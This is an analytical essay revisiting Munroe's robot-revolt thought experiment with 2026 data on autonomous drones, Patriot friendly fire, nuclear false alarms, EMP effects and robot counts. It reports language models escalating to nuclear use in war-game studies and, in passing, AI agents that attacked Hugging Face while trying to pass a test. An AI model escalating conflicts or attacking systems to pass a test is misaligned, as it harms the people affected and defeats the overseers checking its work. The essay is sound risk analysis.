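Another objection is that the country may have enough stored food. A recent American maize harvest was around 380 million tonnes, more than a tonne for every resident, and about 250 kilograms would provide one person with enough calories for a year. Most of the maize normally goes to animal feed, fuel and exports. If the blackout began soon after the harvest, there would be enough calories for everyone, but the maize would have to get from silos in Iowa to people in New York without working fuel pumps, railway signals or payment systems. That could still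 go terribly wrong, though diesel engines, foreign ships and the army would help somewhat.

Engineers also disagree about whether a pulse would cause such a long blackout. The Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that an attack could black out a region but would permanently damage only a few of the largest transformers, which are the hardest parts to replace. Supporters of the commission's view thought this was far too optimistic. The institute gets most of its money from power companies, which would have to pay for stronger protection.

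Even if these objections are right, a year-long blackout would kill people. Nearly two million Americans have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks if they couldn't get insulin. Without working pumps and treatment plants, people in cities would drink dirty water. Millions of deaths seem plausible if outside help failed, but a death rate of 90% looks like a guess.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017 and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. A household survey led by Harvard researchers produced a higher but much less certain estimate of 4,645 by the end of 2017, with an interval of 793 to 8,498.

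The George Washington University estimate for Puerto Rico comes to about 900 deaths per million people, far more than in any of the short blackouts. The EMP claim implies 900,000 per million, a thousand times as many. Puerto Rico isn't a fair test of that claim, since the storm itself killed people, many residents left the island, and the mainland sent generators, fuel and food. In a national blackout, no unaffected part of the country could take people in or send supplies.

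The short blackouts are also a poor guide. Scaling Spain's 167 deaths in ten hours up to a full year gives about 146,000, or 0.3% of the population. But during those ten hours people still had charged batteries, food at home and diesel, so the later weeks would be much worse than the first day.

A blackout lasting weeks could happen without a nuclear weapon. At about 2 a.m. on 15 February 2021, the Texas grid was four minutes and 37 seconds from total collapse, according to its operator, which cut power to millions of customers to prevent it. The temperature was below freezing, and restarting the whole grid could have taken weeks.

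## What could existing weapons do if they failed or were turned against people?

People build weapons to kill, so a weapon can do terrible harm while working as intended. In robot-revolt stories, the machines also decide whom to kill, and some existing weapons make part of that decision.

An attack has four stages. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, and then fires or steers a weapon at it. The table shows who or what usually does each.

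| Weapon | Detect | Identify | Choose | Fire or steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Person |
| Drone with automatic final guidance | Person | Person | Person | Machine steers the last stretch |
| Drone that searches an area | Machine | Machine | Machine, in an area people picked | Machine |
| Radar-directed anti-aircraft gun | Machine | Machine and person | Person | Machine aims, person fires |
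| Patriot missile battery, semi-automatic mode | Machine | Machine and person | Person | Machine |
| Patriot missile battery, automatic mode | Machine | Machine and person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |

The Patriot entries are based on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley worked on the system for over 35 years, mostly as a US Army psychologist. Some naval guns, such as the American Phalanx, can also go through all four stages automatically, because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react.

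Machines were choosing targets long before modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any anti-aircraft radar it detects, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The International Committee of the Red Cross says such weapons work from a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The person who launches one doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. A radar signal is a fairly safe profile, much safer than the shape of a person or a lorry, because few civilians carry a radar.

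### Drones in Ukraine

People steer most of the attack drones in Ukraine by remote control. The best known is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers through its camera and usually crashes into the target. Ukraine made about 3 million of them in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. Army Technology (2026) puts Ukraine's total drone output that year at 4 to 5 million. The government plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*.

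Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributed 70–80% of Russian dead and wounded to them, and the Kyiv Independent puts their share of all casualties at about 80%. The higher percentages in the news, such as the one in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), refer to strikes, many of which hit vehicles or equipment. Thomas's figure is a claim by Ukraine's former defence minister.

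The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) claims that drones killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers in the first half of 2026, or about one for every five strikes. In 2025, Ukraine claimed 819,737 strikes, or one for every five or six drones it made. Combining the ratios from the two years suggests that Ukraine builds roughly 25 to 30 drones for each Russian soldier it kills or seriously wounds. The estimate is crude because some drones only carry cameras and others are still in storage. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting high numbers, and there is no independent count of Russian losses to check them against.

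United Nations monitors counted 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine in 2025, more than twice as many casualties as in 2024.

In nearly all of these cases, as far as anyone knows, a person chose the target, but software increasingly helps to hit it. With automatic final guidance, the pilot marks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that this raises the share of FPV drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A guidance module costs $50 to $100. In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI, equal to about 0.5% of its drone production that year.

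CSIS also found that no weapon in Ukraine could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. That finding is now out of date, at least for some long-range drones. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, describes the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine can launch towards an area more than 100 miles away. People choose the area, and the drone's software finds and tracks Russian military vehicles there. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting altogether. The incentive is strong, because guidance costing less than $100 makes drones hit their targets several times as often.

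### Has a machine chosen whom to kill?

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators had sent the drone to the station, but its software picked the final target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and blew up there.

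Part of the evidence is that the drones had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that this proves little by itself, because a drone on a pre-set route doesn't need them either. The stronger evidence is code that Ukrainian specialists found in an unencrypted computer module, which lists the kinds of object to attack. However, the two intact drones that the reporters saw came from earlier attacks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, provided the findings are correct.

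The headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) overstates the drone's autonomy, since people chose the petrol station as the target. The software selected at most which part of the station to hit, and the drone missed that part. There is no evidence that the software detected the three victims, let alone selected them. Some soldiers have probably died because a Hornet or a similar drone selected their vehicle, but no reliable count exists. Drones have killed tens of thousands of people, but very few deaths are known to have resulted from a machine selecting its own target.

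An earlier case received more attention, though the evidence for it was weaker. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on the civil war in Libya, including an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone, had hunted down retreating fighters and their convoys. Many articles followed, including Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021).

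The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and reported that people had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. It didn't establish that any Kargu-2 attacked without that link, or that any killed a person. The panel's sentence about the attacks joins the two kinds of aircraft with "or", so it doesn't specify which kind attacked, and it says they engaged their targets "remotely". Forces in the same offensive were also firing howitzers and rockets, which makes it even harder to tell what killed anyone.

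In the extract that Rešlová reprints, a later sentence about "significant casualties" seems to refer to the Pantsir anti-aircraft systems the fighters were using, though The Verge took it to mean the fighters themselves. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks the report strongly implies autonomous use, but he says a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or its software controls it. The panel published no flight data or software that could settle the question, so the Zaporizhzhia case is better evidence despite its gaps.

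### When weapons malfunction

Friendly fire is a more familiar danger of automated weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, returning from a mission in March. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. According to a British minister's statement in The Register (2004), the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, partly because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*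 (2004) reports.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. In April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile flew to where the ballistic missile would have been and hit a US Navy F/A-18. The official investigation reached a slightly different conclusion, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

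Even a very accurate system would have made some mistakes in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements with Iraqi missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Two of the 11 actual engagements were mistakes. The operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

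Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode this way. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds. He says officials often consider a weapon under human control if there is "a warm body" at the console. The Army changed its procedures and training after 2003, but he still considered the training too short. Other systems have also shot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, an American warship shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea after taking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

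A weapon can also kill people without identifying anything. On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were training with a line of eight anti-aircraft guns 20 metres apart when one of the guns fired on them, killing nine and injuring 15. Technicians had just repaired that gun, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that an official inquiry traced a gun's failure to a broken mechanical connection. The gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells. An earlier Mail & Guardian article, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), had described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells. Engelbrecht says the swing and burst took two seconds, while the defence minister told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. Both times were too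 short for anyone to stop the gun. One defence engineer alleged that stops which would have limited its swing were missing.

Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of South Africa's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same part had already failed in another country, and the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. This common-cause weakness involved no software, and a warning after the earlier failure might have prevented the deaths.

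### Fuel, ammunition, crews and radio links

Munroe expected many military drones to be stuck in hangars and the rest to run out of fuel and missiles quickly. When he wrote, the US military had about 7,500 drones, but only about 160 of them were large Predators and Reapers. There are now far more drones in the world, but most of the limits he described still apply.

A small FPV drone flies for perhaps 20 minutes, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister quoted by RBC-Ukraine says the strike zone is up to 20 kilometres deep. Most of these drones can attack only once, so a hostile force that had used up the ones it seized would need the factories and their workers to supply more.

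Advanced missiles run out sooner than cheaper weapons. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. At that rate, a year's production would last less than three and a half months. Each missile costs more than $3 million. A Ukrainian interceptor drone that can do the same job against other drones costs about $2,500, so ammunition supply limits the cheapest weapons much less.

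Somebody also has to charge the batteries, attach the explosives and put the drones where they can take off. This excludes most drones in a warehouse from Munroe's scenario, but people can do the work in advance. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones hidden in wooden structures on lorries. The roofs opened by remote control, so no launch crew had to be there. The operation had taken about 18 months to prepare, and people did nearly all of that work.

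Radio links are another weak point, because jamming can cut off a remotely piloted drone from whoever is controlling it, whether owner or hijacker. Software that lets the drone finish its attack without a link solves this problem but makes the drone harder to call back. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and threaten its own side or civilians. To redirect such a drone, an intruder would probably have to change its program before take-off.

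In 2026, President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers had surrendered. There is no sign that the robots planned the attack themselves. In a similar operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder.

### Could computers mislead people into a nuclear launch?

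In Munroe's most serious case, hostile computers give false information to the people who turn the nuclear launch keys. They could do this because computers communicate and display information at every level of the launch decision. Some people would ignore a false order, Munroe writes, "but some certainly wouldn't".

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 nuclear warheads were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

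A false launch order, unlike a false warning, would have to convince the launch crews. American crews check the codes in an order against codes locked in a safe. In the underground missile force, two officers then have to turn their keys together, and normally a crew in another launch centre has to do the same. Taking over a display screen would not give an intruder the right codes. Munroe's scenario avoids this problem by assuming that every computer is hostile, including any that handle the codes.

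A false warning could lead to a nuclear launch without anyone else obtaining the launch codes, because a president who believed missiles were on their way could give a genuine order. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than 15 minutes. After detection and a briefing, the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

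Accidents have already caused false warnings of attack. In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have detected real missiles, and none had detected any. They ended the alert within minutes, but fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, had already taken off.

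On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the satellites and radars showed no attack. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines with messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced the zeros with other digits. The same fault caused another alert three days later. Engineers then changed the test messages so they no longer looked like reports of an attack.

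The most famous false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Operators who examined the satellite's images could not see a missile, and ground radars later detected nothing. The satellite had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so people who say he alone prevented a war are guessing what his superiors would have done.

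None of these alarms led to a launch, but three cases are too few to show that the risk was low. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a chance of launch as high as 63% per alarm. The checks are a better reason for confidence, because in 1979 and 1980 officers could compare the screens with sensors that did not share the fault. Nobody was trying to deceive the officers in either year.

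Munroe's scenario takes away both advantages. If every satellite, radar and telephone exchange supplied the same false picture, officers could rely only on judgement like Petrov's, and a competent deceiver would simulate a more convincing attack than five missiles. A human intruder would have to break into several military systems and make their data agree, which is much harder than feeding false data to one. Munroe's argument is therefore sound if all the computers are hostile, but it is a poor guide to how likely a real deception would be.

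### Human control and AI advice

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions about using them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equally clear public promise. The existing promises are political statements that no inspections verify, and a later government can abandon them.

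The American wording suits Munroe's problem better because it mentions information as well as decisions. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision, so a president who launched missiles because a computer showed a false attack would not violate it.

Rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. China has said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that few existing weapons would qualify. The ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects users can't predict. In 2021, it believed its proposals matched what armies were already doing, since they mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects and away from civilians. The attack on the petrol station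 in Zaporizhzhia suggests this is no longer true everywhere.

Little is publicly known about how far armed forces use AI in nuclear warning. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help commanders deal with large amounts of data but must never make the decision for them. Used well, AI might give a president a few more minutes to think. But if it combined the satellite and radar reports into a single summary, officers might no longer see the separate sources that showed the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false. Much like the Patriot crews, they would then have a high-confidence classification on the screen and about a minute to question it.

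Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers in war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his 21 simulated crises. The models had only the information the researchers gave them and nobody could die, so these results don't predict what would happen in a real crisis, but they are a good reason not to give such a model's advice much weight.

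### Would an electromagnetic pulse stop the machines?

Munroe finds some hope in the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear explosion. He argues that machines would endanger themselves by bombing people, because they would also hit computers in the same places. A few explosions in the upper atmosphere might also "wipe [the machines] out almost completely".

Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion on or near the ground knock electrons out of the surrounding air, producing a very strong electromagnetic pulse close to the bomb. The strong fields extend only a few kilometres, and much of the equipment in that area would be in the blast or the fire anyway. Long cables can carry surges further.

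An explosion above about 30 kilometres works differently. The gamma rays spread out until they reach denser air below, where the electrons they release curve in the Earth's magnetic field and send a pulse towards the ground. The pulse can reach every place with a direct line of sight to the bomb. For an explosion at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, the distance to the edge of that area, measured along the ground, is

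*d* = *R* × arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*))

With the angle in radians, the formula gives the pulse a reach of about 1,100 kilometres for an explosion at an altitude of 100 kilometres and 2,200 for one at 400. It doesn't predict the damage, which varies a great deal within the area.

In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, some 300 street lights failed, burglar alarms went off and a telephone link broke down. Most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern microchips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962, and a bomb designed to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse could do more damage.

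Tests on vehicles also suggest that Munroe was too optimistic about disabling the machines. The EMP Commission exposed 37 cars, from model years 1986 to 2002, to a simulated pulse. The cars that were switched off showed no effects. Three of the running cars stalled at high field strengths, but drivers could have restarted them. Newer cars contain far more electronics, so they might do worse. Armed forces also shield some of their most important equipment, including nuclear command systems, from such pulses.

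The power grid is more vulnerable to a high-altitude nuclear explosion than a parked car or a drone in a crate, because long lines pick up the slower part of the electromagnetic pulse. The explosion could therefore stop many machines indirectly, by leaving them with nowhere to recharge. They would take hours or days to stop, and the blackout would also affect the people who set off the bomb.

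## What would happen if every machine turned on people today?

Munroe's 2012 answer depended on how many machines there were and what they could do, and both have changed. This section repeats his exercise but assumes that every machine in use in October 2026 starts attacking people at the same moment. The earlier rules still apply, so nobody can invent new hardware or software for the attack.

Factory robots are the best counted. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in operation in 2025 at 5 million, about four times as many as when Munroe wrote. For most other robots, the federation, an industry association, publishes sales figures. According to its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, such as warehouse carriers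 and floor cleaners, along with 34.2 million household robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These figures cover only 238 suppliers, so the number of such robots in use must be considerably higher.

Other numbers in the table are rougher. The phone figure is the industry association GSMA's number for people with a mobile subscription. The driverless car figure adds the Waymo cars recalled in December 2025 to Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan and leaves out every other operator. Nobody seems to count laboratory robots.

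| Machine | Number | Can it find and reach people? | What stops it | Munroe's verdict, 2012 | Verdict, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robots | Unknown | Some can see, walk and open doors | Falls, flat batteries | They crash into the door | More get out of the room, but too few to matter |
| Phones | About 5.8 billion users | Already beside people, but can't move | No means of hitting anyone | Sore toes | Sore toes, false messages and no emergency calls |
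| Parked cars | About 275 million (US) | Many newer ones have cameras; very few can drive themselves | Walls, trees, other parked cars | Blind and mostly harmless | Somewhat more dangerous |
| Moving cars | About 12.7 million (US) | The occupants are inside | The driver, or a crash | A heavy toll, but not decisive | The same, with less control for the driver |
| Driverless cars | More than 4,000 | Yes, on streets they know | Crashes, blocked roads, flat batteries | Not considered | The most dangerous cars individually, but few |
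| Factory arms | 5 million | Only people within reach | Bolts, fences, the power switch | Dangerous up close, otherwise no real change | The same, with four times as many |
| Service robots | 34.2 million household and almost 250,000 professional sold in 2025 | Most can move around one floor | Low weight, stairs, closed doors | A joke about Roombas | Trips and bruises at home, some crushing in warehouses |
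| Humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Some can; many need a remote operator | Falls, flat batteries | Not considered separately | Dangerous to anyone beside them, but very few |
| Drones | Millions, mostly military | Armed ones can | Short range, no one to load them | Dangerous, but soon out of fuel and missiles | Far more of them, with much the same limits |

### How many cars are moving?

Munroe's estimate of ten million moving cars is easy to update. With the 8,760 hours in a year written out, his calculation is:

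**cars moving = annual miles ÷ 8,760 ÷ 30**

His figure of three trillion miles gives 11.4 million cars before rounding. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* estimates that Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, and the agency's *Moving 12-Month Total Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) gives 3,336 billion for the year to April 2026. The later figure gives about 12.7 million vehicles, including lorries and buses.

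The mileage is fairly reliable, but the speed is Munroe's guess. At an average of 25 miles per hour, there would be 15.2 million vehicles on the road, and at 40 there would be 9.5 million. The result also averages day and night, so an attack at five in the afternoon would catch many more people on the road than one at three in the morning. About one in 23 of the country's roughly 290 million registered vehicles is moving at an average moment.

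With 12.7 million moving cars instead of ten million, the earlier worked example gives about 1.1 million injuries and 16,000 deaths. American roads had 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026 (Potter, 2026, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*), so the attack would kill about as many people in ten minutes as ordinary driving does in six months.

We can't defend 16,000 as a forecast because nobody has measured the share of cars that would obey, so a range is better. At 1.5 people per vehicle, about 19 million people are in moving vehicles at an average moment. The toll would be 19,000 if one in a thousand of them died, and about 950,000 if one in twenty did. Even the higher figure, about 0.3% of the American population, is consistent with Munroe's verdict of "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one."

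### Which of Munroe's assumptions have weakened?

Munroe expected drivers to fight back, because a steel shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. Nearly all cars still have one. Tesla's Cybertruck, which went on sale in late 2023, steers entirely by electrical signals, but there are few of them.

More importantly, most newer cars have an electric motor that helps steer, and a hostile program could use it to pull against the driver. The driver might well be stronger than the motor, but a second of wrong steering is enough to put a car into oncoming traffic. In 2016, a year after they stopped the Jeep on the highway, Miller and Valasek showed that they could turn the steering wheel of the same model at speed, though they had to plug a laptop into the car.

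Munroe also suggested pulling the parking brake. Many newer cars replace the lever with a button that only sends a request to a computer. The brake pedal is more likely to work, since in most cars it still pushes fluid to the brakes directly.

His claim that parked cars would have "no way to find us" is also weaker now. The United States has required rear-view cameras in new cars sold there since 2018, and most new cars also have a forward camera or radar that detects pedestrians so the car can brake for them. Someone who rewrote the braking software could make a car accelerate towards a person instead.

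A car with emergency braking would still be bad at finding people to hit, because the system only has to detect somebody who is already in front of the car. To leave a driveway, follow a street and look for people, a car needs software like Waymo's and the sensors and computers to run it. The average American car is also nearly 13 years old, according to the market research firm S&P Global Mobility, so much of the fleet dates from about the time of Munroe's essay.

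The premise about doors has changed most. In the 2018 video that explain xkcd describes, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot walks up to a closed door and stops. A second robot, with an arm on its back, grasps the handle, opens the door, holds it for the first and follows it through. The handle was a lever, which is easier to turn than a round knob, but Munroe could no longer assume that the best robots would never leave the room. In his comic about the video, one character suggests that the robots are the ones in mortal danger, given how people react to threats.

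That leaves tens of millions of household robots that have no hands, and a closed door still defeats them.

If the earlier illustrative figures for a fenced factory arm applied to 5 million arms, between 2,500 and 15,000 people would be injured worldwide, depending on how many had cut the power before going through the gate. Everyone else could walk away, because the arms are bolted to the floor. The International Federation of Robotics counts 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees.

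However, a growing number of heavy robots are not bolted down. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of the professional robots sold in 2025. A warehouse robot that carries goods can pin a person against a rack, much as the cart in Flat Rock struck Robert Williams. These robots usually need a flat floor, so they would have trouble getting beyond the loading bay.

Humanoids are the least important of the new machines for now, though they get the most attention. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions and companies collecting training data for AI models bought them. The carmakers testing humanoids have at most a few dozen per plant. The federation's definition of a humanoid doesn't require legs, and it excludes consumer and military models.

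If every one of those 7,000 humanoids killed the person next to it, fewer people would die than die on American roads in three months. That may soon change, because Bank of America estimates that companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Reuters. The bank may be using a broader definition of humanoid, and many of the robots will need a remote operator to do anything complicated, but even a robot with very limited abilities can injure someone by falling on them.

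Phones have become much better at deceiving people because software can now imitate a relative's voice, though they have gained no new way to attack anyone physically. In Munroe's scenario they would also block emergency calls or give false warnings, which would add to the deaths caused by every other machine in the table.

### Airliners and surgical robots

Munroe's survey leaves out aircraft with people in them. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year. If an average flight lasts two hours, his method gives

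5 billion × 2 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 million people

in the air at an average moment. In many modern airliners, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Those pilots would have much less chance than a driver with a steering shaft. Pilots of a Boeing 737 can still move some of the control surfaces through cables, but the two MAX crashes show that a program with control of only one part of the tail can defeat a trained crew. Passengers can't get out, either. Airliners could therefore kill more people in the first hour than all the robots in the table, and possibly more than the cars.

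Surgical robots are another omission. The federation counted 8,400 sold in 2025, 57% more than the year before. Surgeons used the most common model, the da Vinci, in about 2.7 million operations in 2024, according to its maker, Intuitive Surgical. If each operation uses the robot for two hours, about 600 patients have its instruments inside them at any given moment, on average. These patients are unconscious and can't move away, so each would be in extreme danger. But few patients would be at risk, and the staff beside them can cut the power.

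### An order of importance

Some of the estimates above span a factor of fifty, so a single total for the whole exercise would mean very little. It is easier to defend an order, starting with the machines that could kill the most people:

1. Nuclear weapons, if false information persuaded people to launch them.
2. Power grids, waterworks and other services. Machines that are attacking people have stopped supplying them, and the deaths would mount over weeks.
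3. Airliners, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people within hours.
4. Moving cars, with a toll somewhere between tens of thousands and a million in the United States alone.
5. Armed drones, mainly near battlefields and on bases where somebody has already loaded them.
6. Driverless cars, factory arms and all other robots, with a toll probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Driverless cars may rank lower than people expect. Each one can detect pedestrians and has no driver to resist, but the table counts only 4,000 of them, and about 3,000 times as many ordinary vehicles are moving on American roads. If each driverless car killed two people before it crashed or got stuck, the total would be 8,000. Two is a guess, and a car on a crowded street could kill more.

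Almost none of the machines in the first four places look like robots. People depend on these machines or are already inside them. That matters much more than the ability to find and chase people, which gives robot stories most of their suspense.

### What does Munroe's stipulation give the machines for free?

Robot-revolt stories depend on five assumptions. Munroe grants the first two, that the machines share a will and that they coordinate, by supposing that they all attack.

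No existing machines share a will to turn on people. Even the AI agents that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. A car, a crane and a hospital pump have no common goal that could become hostile, so somebody would have to write a hostile program for each.

Whoever wrote the software for such an attack would also need a way to install it. Many factory arms and older cars have no internet connection, so a person would have to visit each one with a cable. The rest run software from thousands of companies. The closest real equivalent to Munroe's stipulation is a malicious or faulty update from one manufacturer. That update could be as large as Tesla's recall in December 2023, which changed the software of more than two million cars, mostly by download. If one car in 23 is moving at an average moment, almost 90,000 of those Teslas would be. An attack on all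 of those would be a national disaster, but they make up less than 1% of the vehicles on American roads.

The stipulation also assumes that the hostile software works. An attacker could hardly test it on every model of car, lift and aircraft beforehand, and software that reaches millions of machines for the first time can fail, as CrowdStrike's update did. Munroe says that robots "never, ever work right". A real attempt at his scenario would therefore probably stop many more machines than it turned into weapons, although stopping machines can also kill people, more slowly.

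Munroe leaves the machines with the bodies they have now, and there are far fewer robots than in the stories. Capek's robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, while in 2026 there are about 1,600 people for every industrial robot. Munroe also gives the machines no new way to get energy or repairs. Some robot vacuum cleaners and warehouse carriers return to their chargers by themselves, but people fuel the cars, load the drones and replace worn parts.

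The last assumption, that people would be helpless, is partly true. A passenger in an airliner or a patient on an operating table could do very little. Most other people could go upstairs, leave the building or, in Munroe's example of a combat robot, sit on the kitchen counter. They could also switch off the electricity at the main breaker.

The same machines already cause workplace deaths, crashes and outages, as official records show, without shared intent or perfect timing. Anyone who wants to do harm can also use them, and people disagree about how much that should worry us.

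### Should people worry about robots?

Munroe is sceptical about robot revolts, but he is concerned about the people who own the robots. In the caption to his 2018 timeline, which explain xkcd reproduces, he notes that flying robots already kill people and adds, "I worry about who the machines give power to." Machines that would fail in a revolt can still be very useful to a government that wants to frighten its citizens.

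In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an article for The Atlantic, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) begin with the deaths of Robert Williams and Kenji Urada. They then cite Layne's figure of 41 workplace deaths, the South African anti-aircraft gun, and Stephen Pettitt, an English patient who died after a robot-assisted heart operation. They add that official reports implicate Tesla's Autopilot in more than 40 deaths. They ask why anyone should worry about a theoretical superintelligent program when there are so many immediate problems. They want governments to regulate robots now, and in particular to settle who is responsible when one hurts somebody.

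Schneier and Ottenheimer argue mainly from history. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts. Companies had claimed that large steam machinery was too complex for hurried safety rules, but after the disaster, engineers demanded risk analysis and the dangers turned out to be understandable. The fire at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in 1911 led to rules on sprinklers and exits, and the sinking of the Titanic in 1912 led to rules on lifeboats. Schneier and Ottenheimer want the rules to come before the disaster this time. Their model is aviation, where investigators examine every airline crash and the whole industry learns from it.

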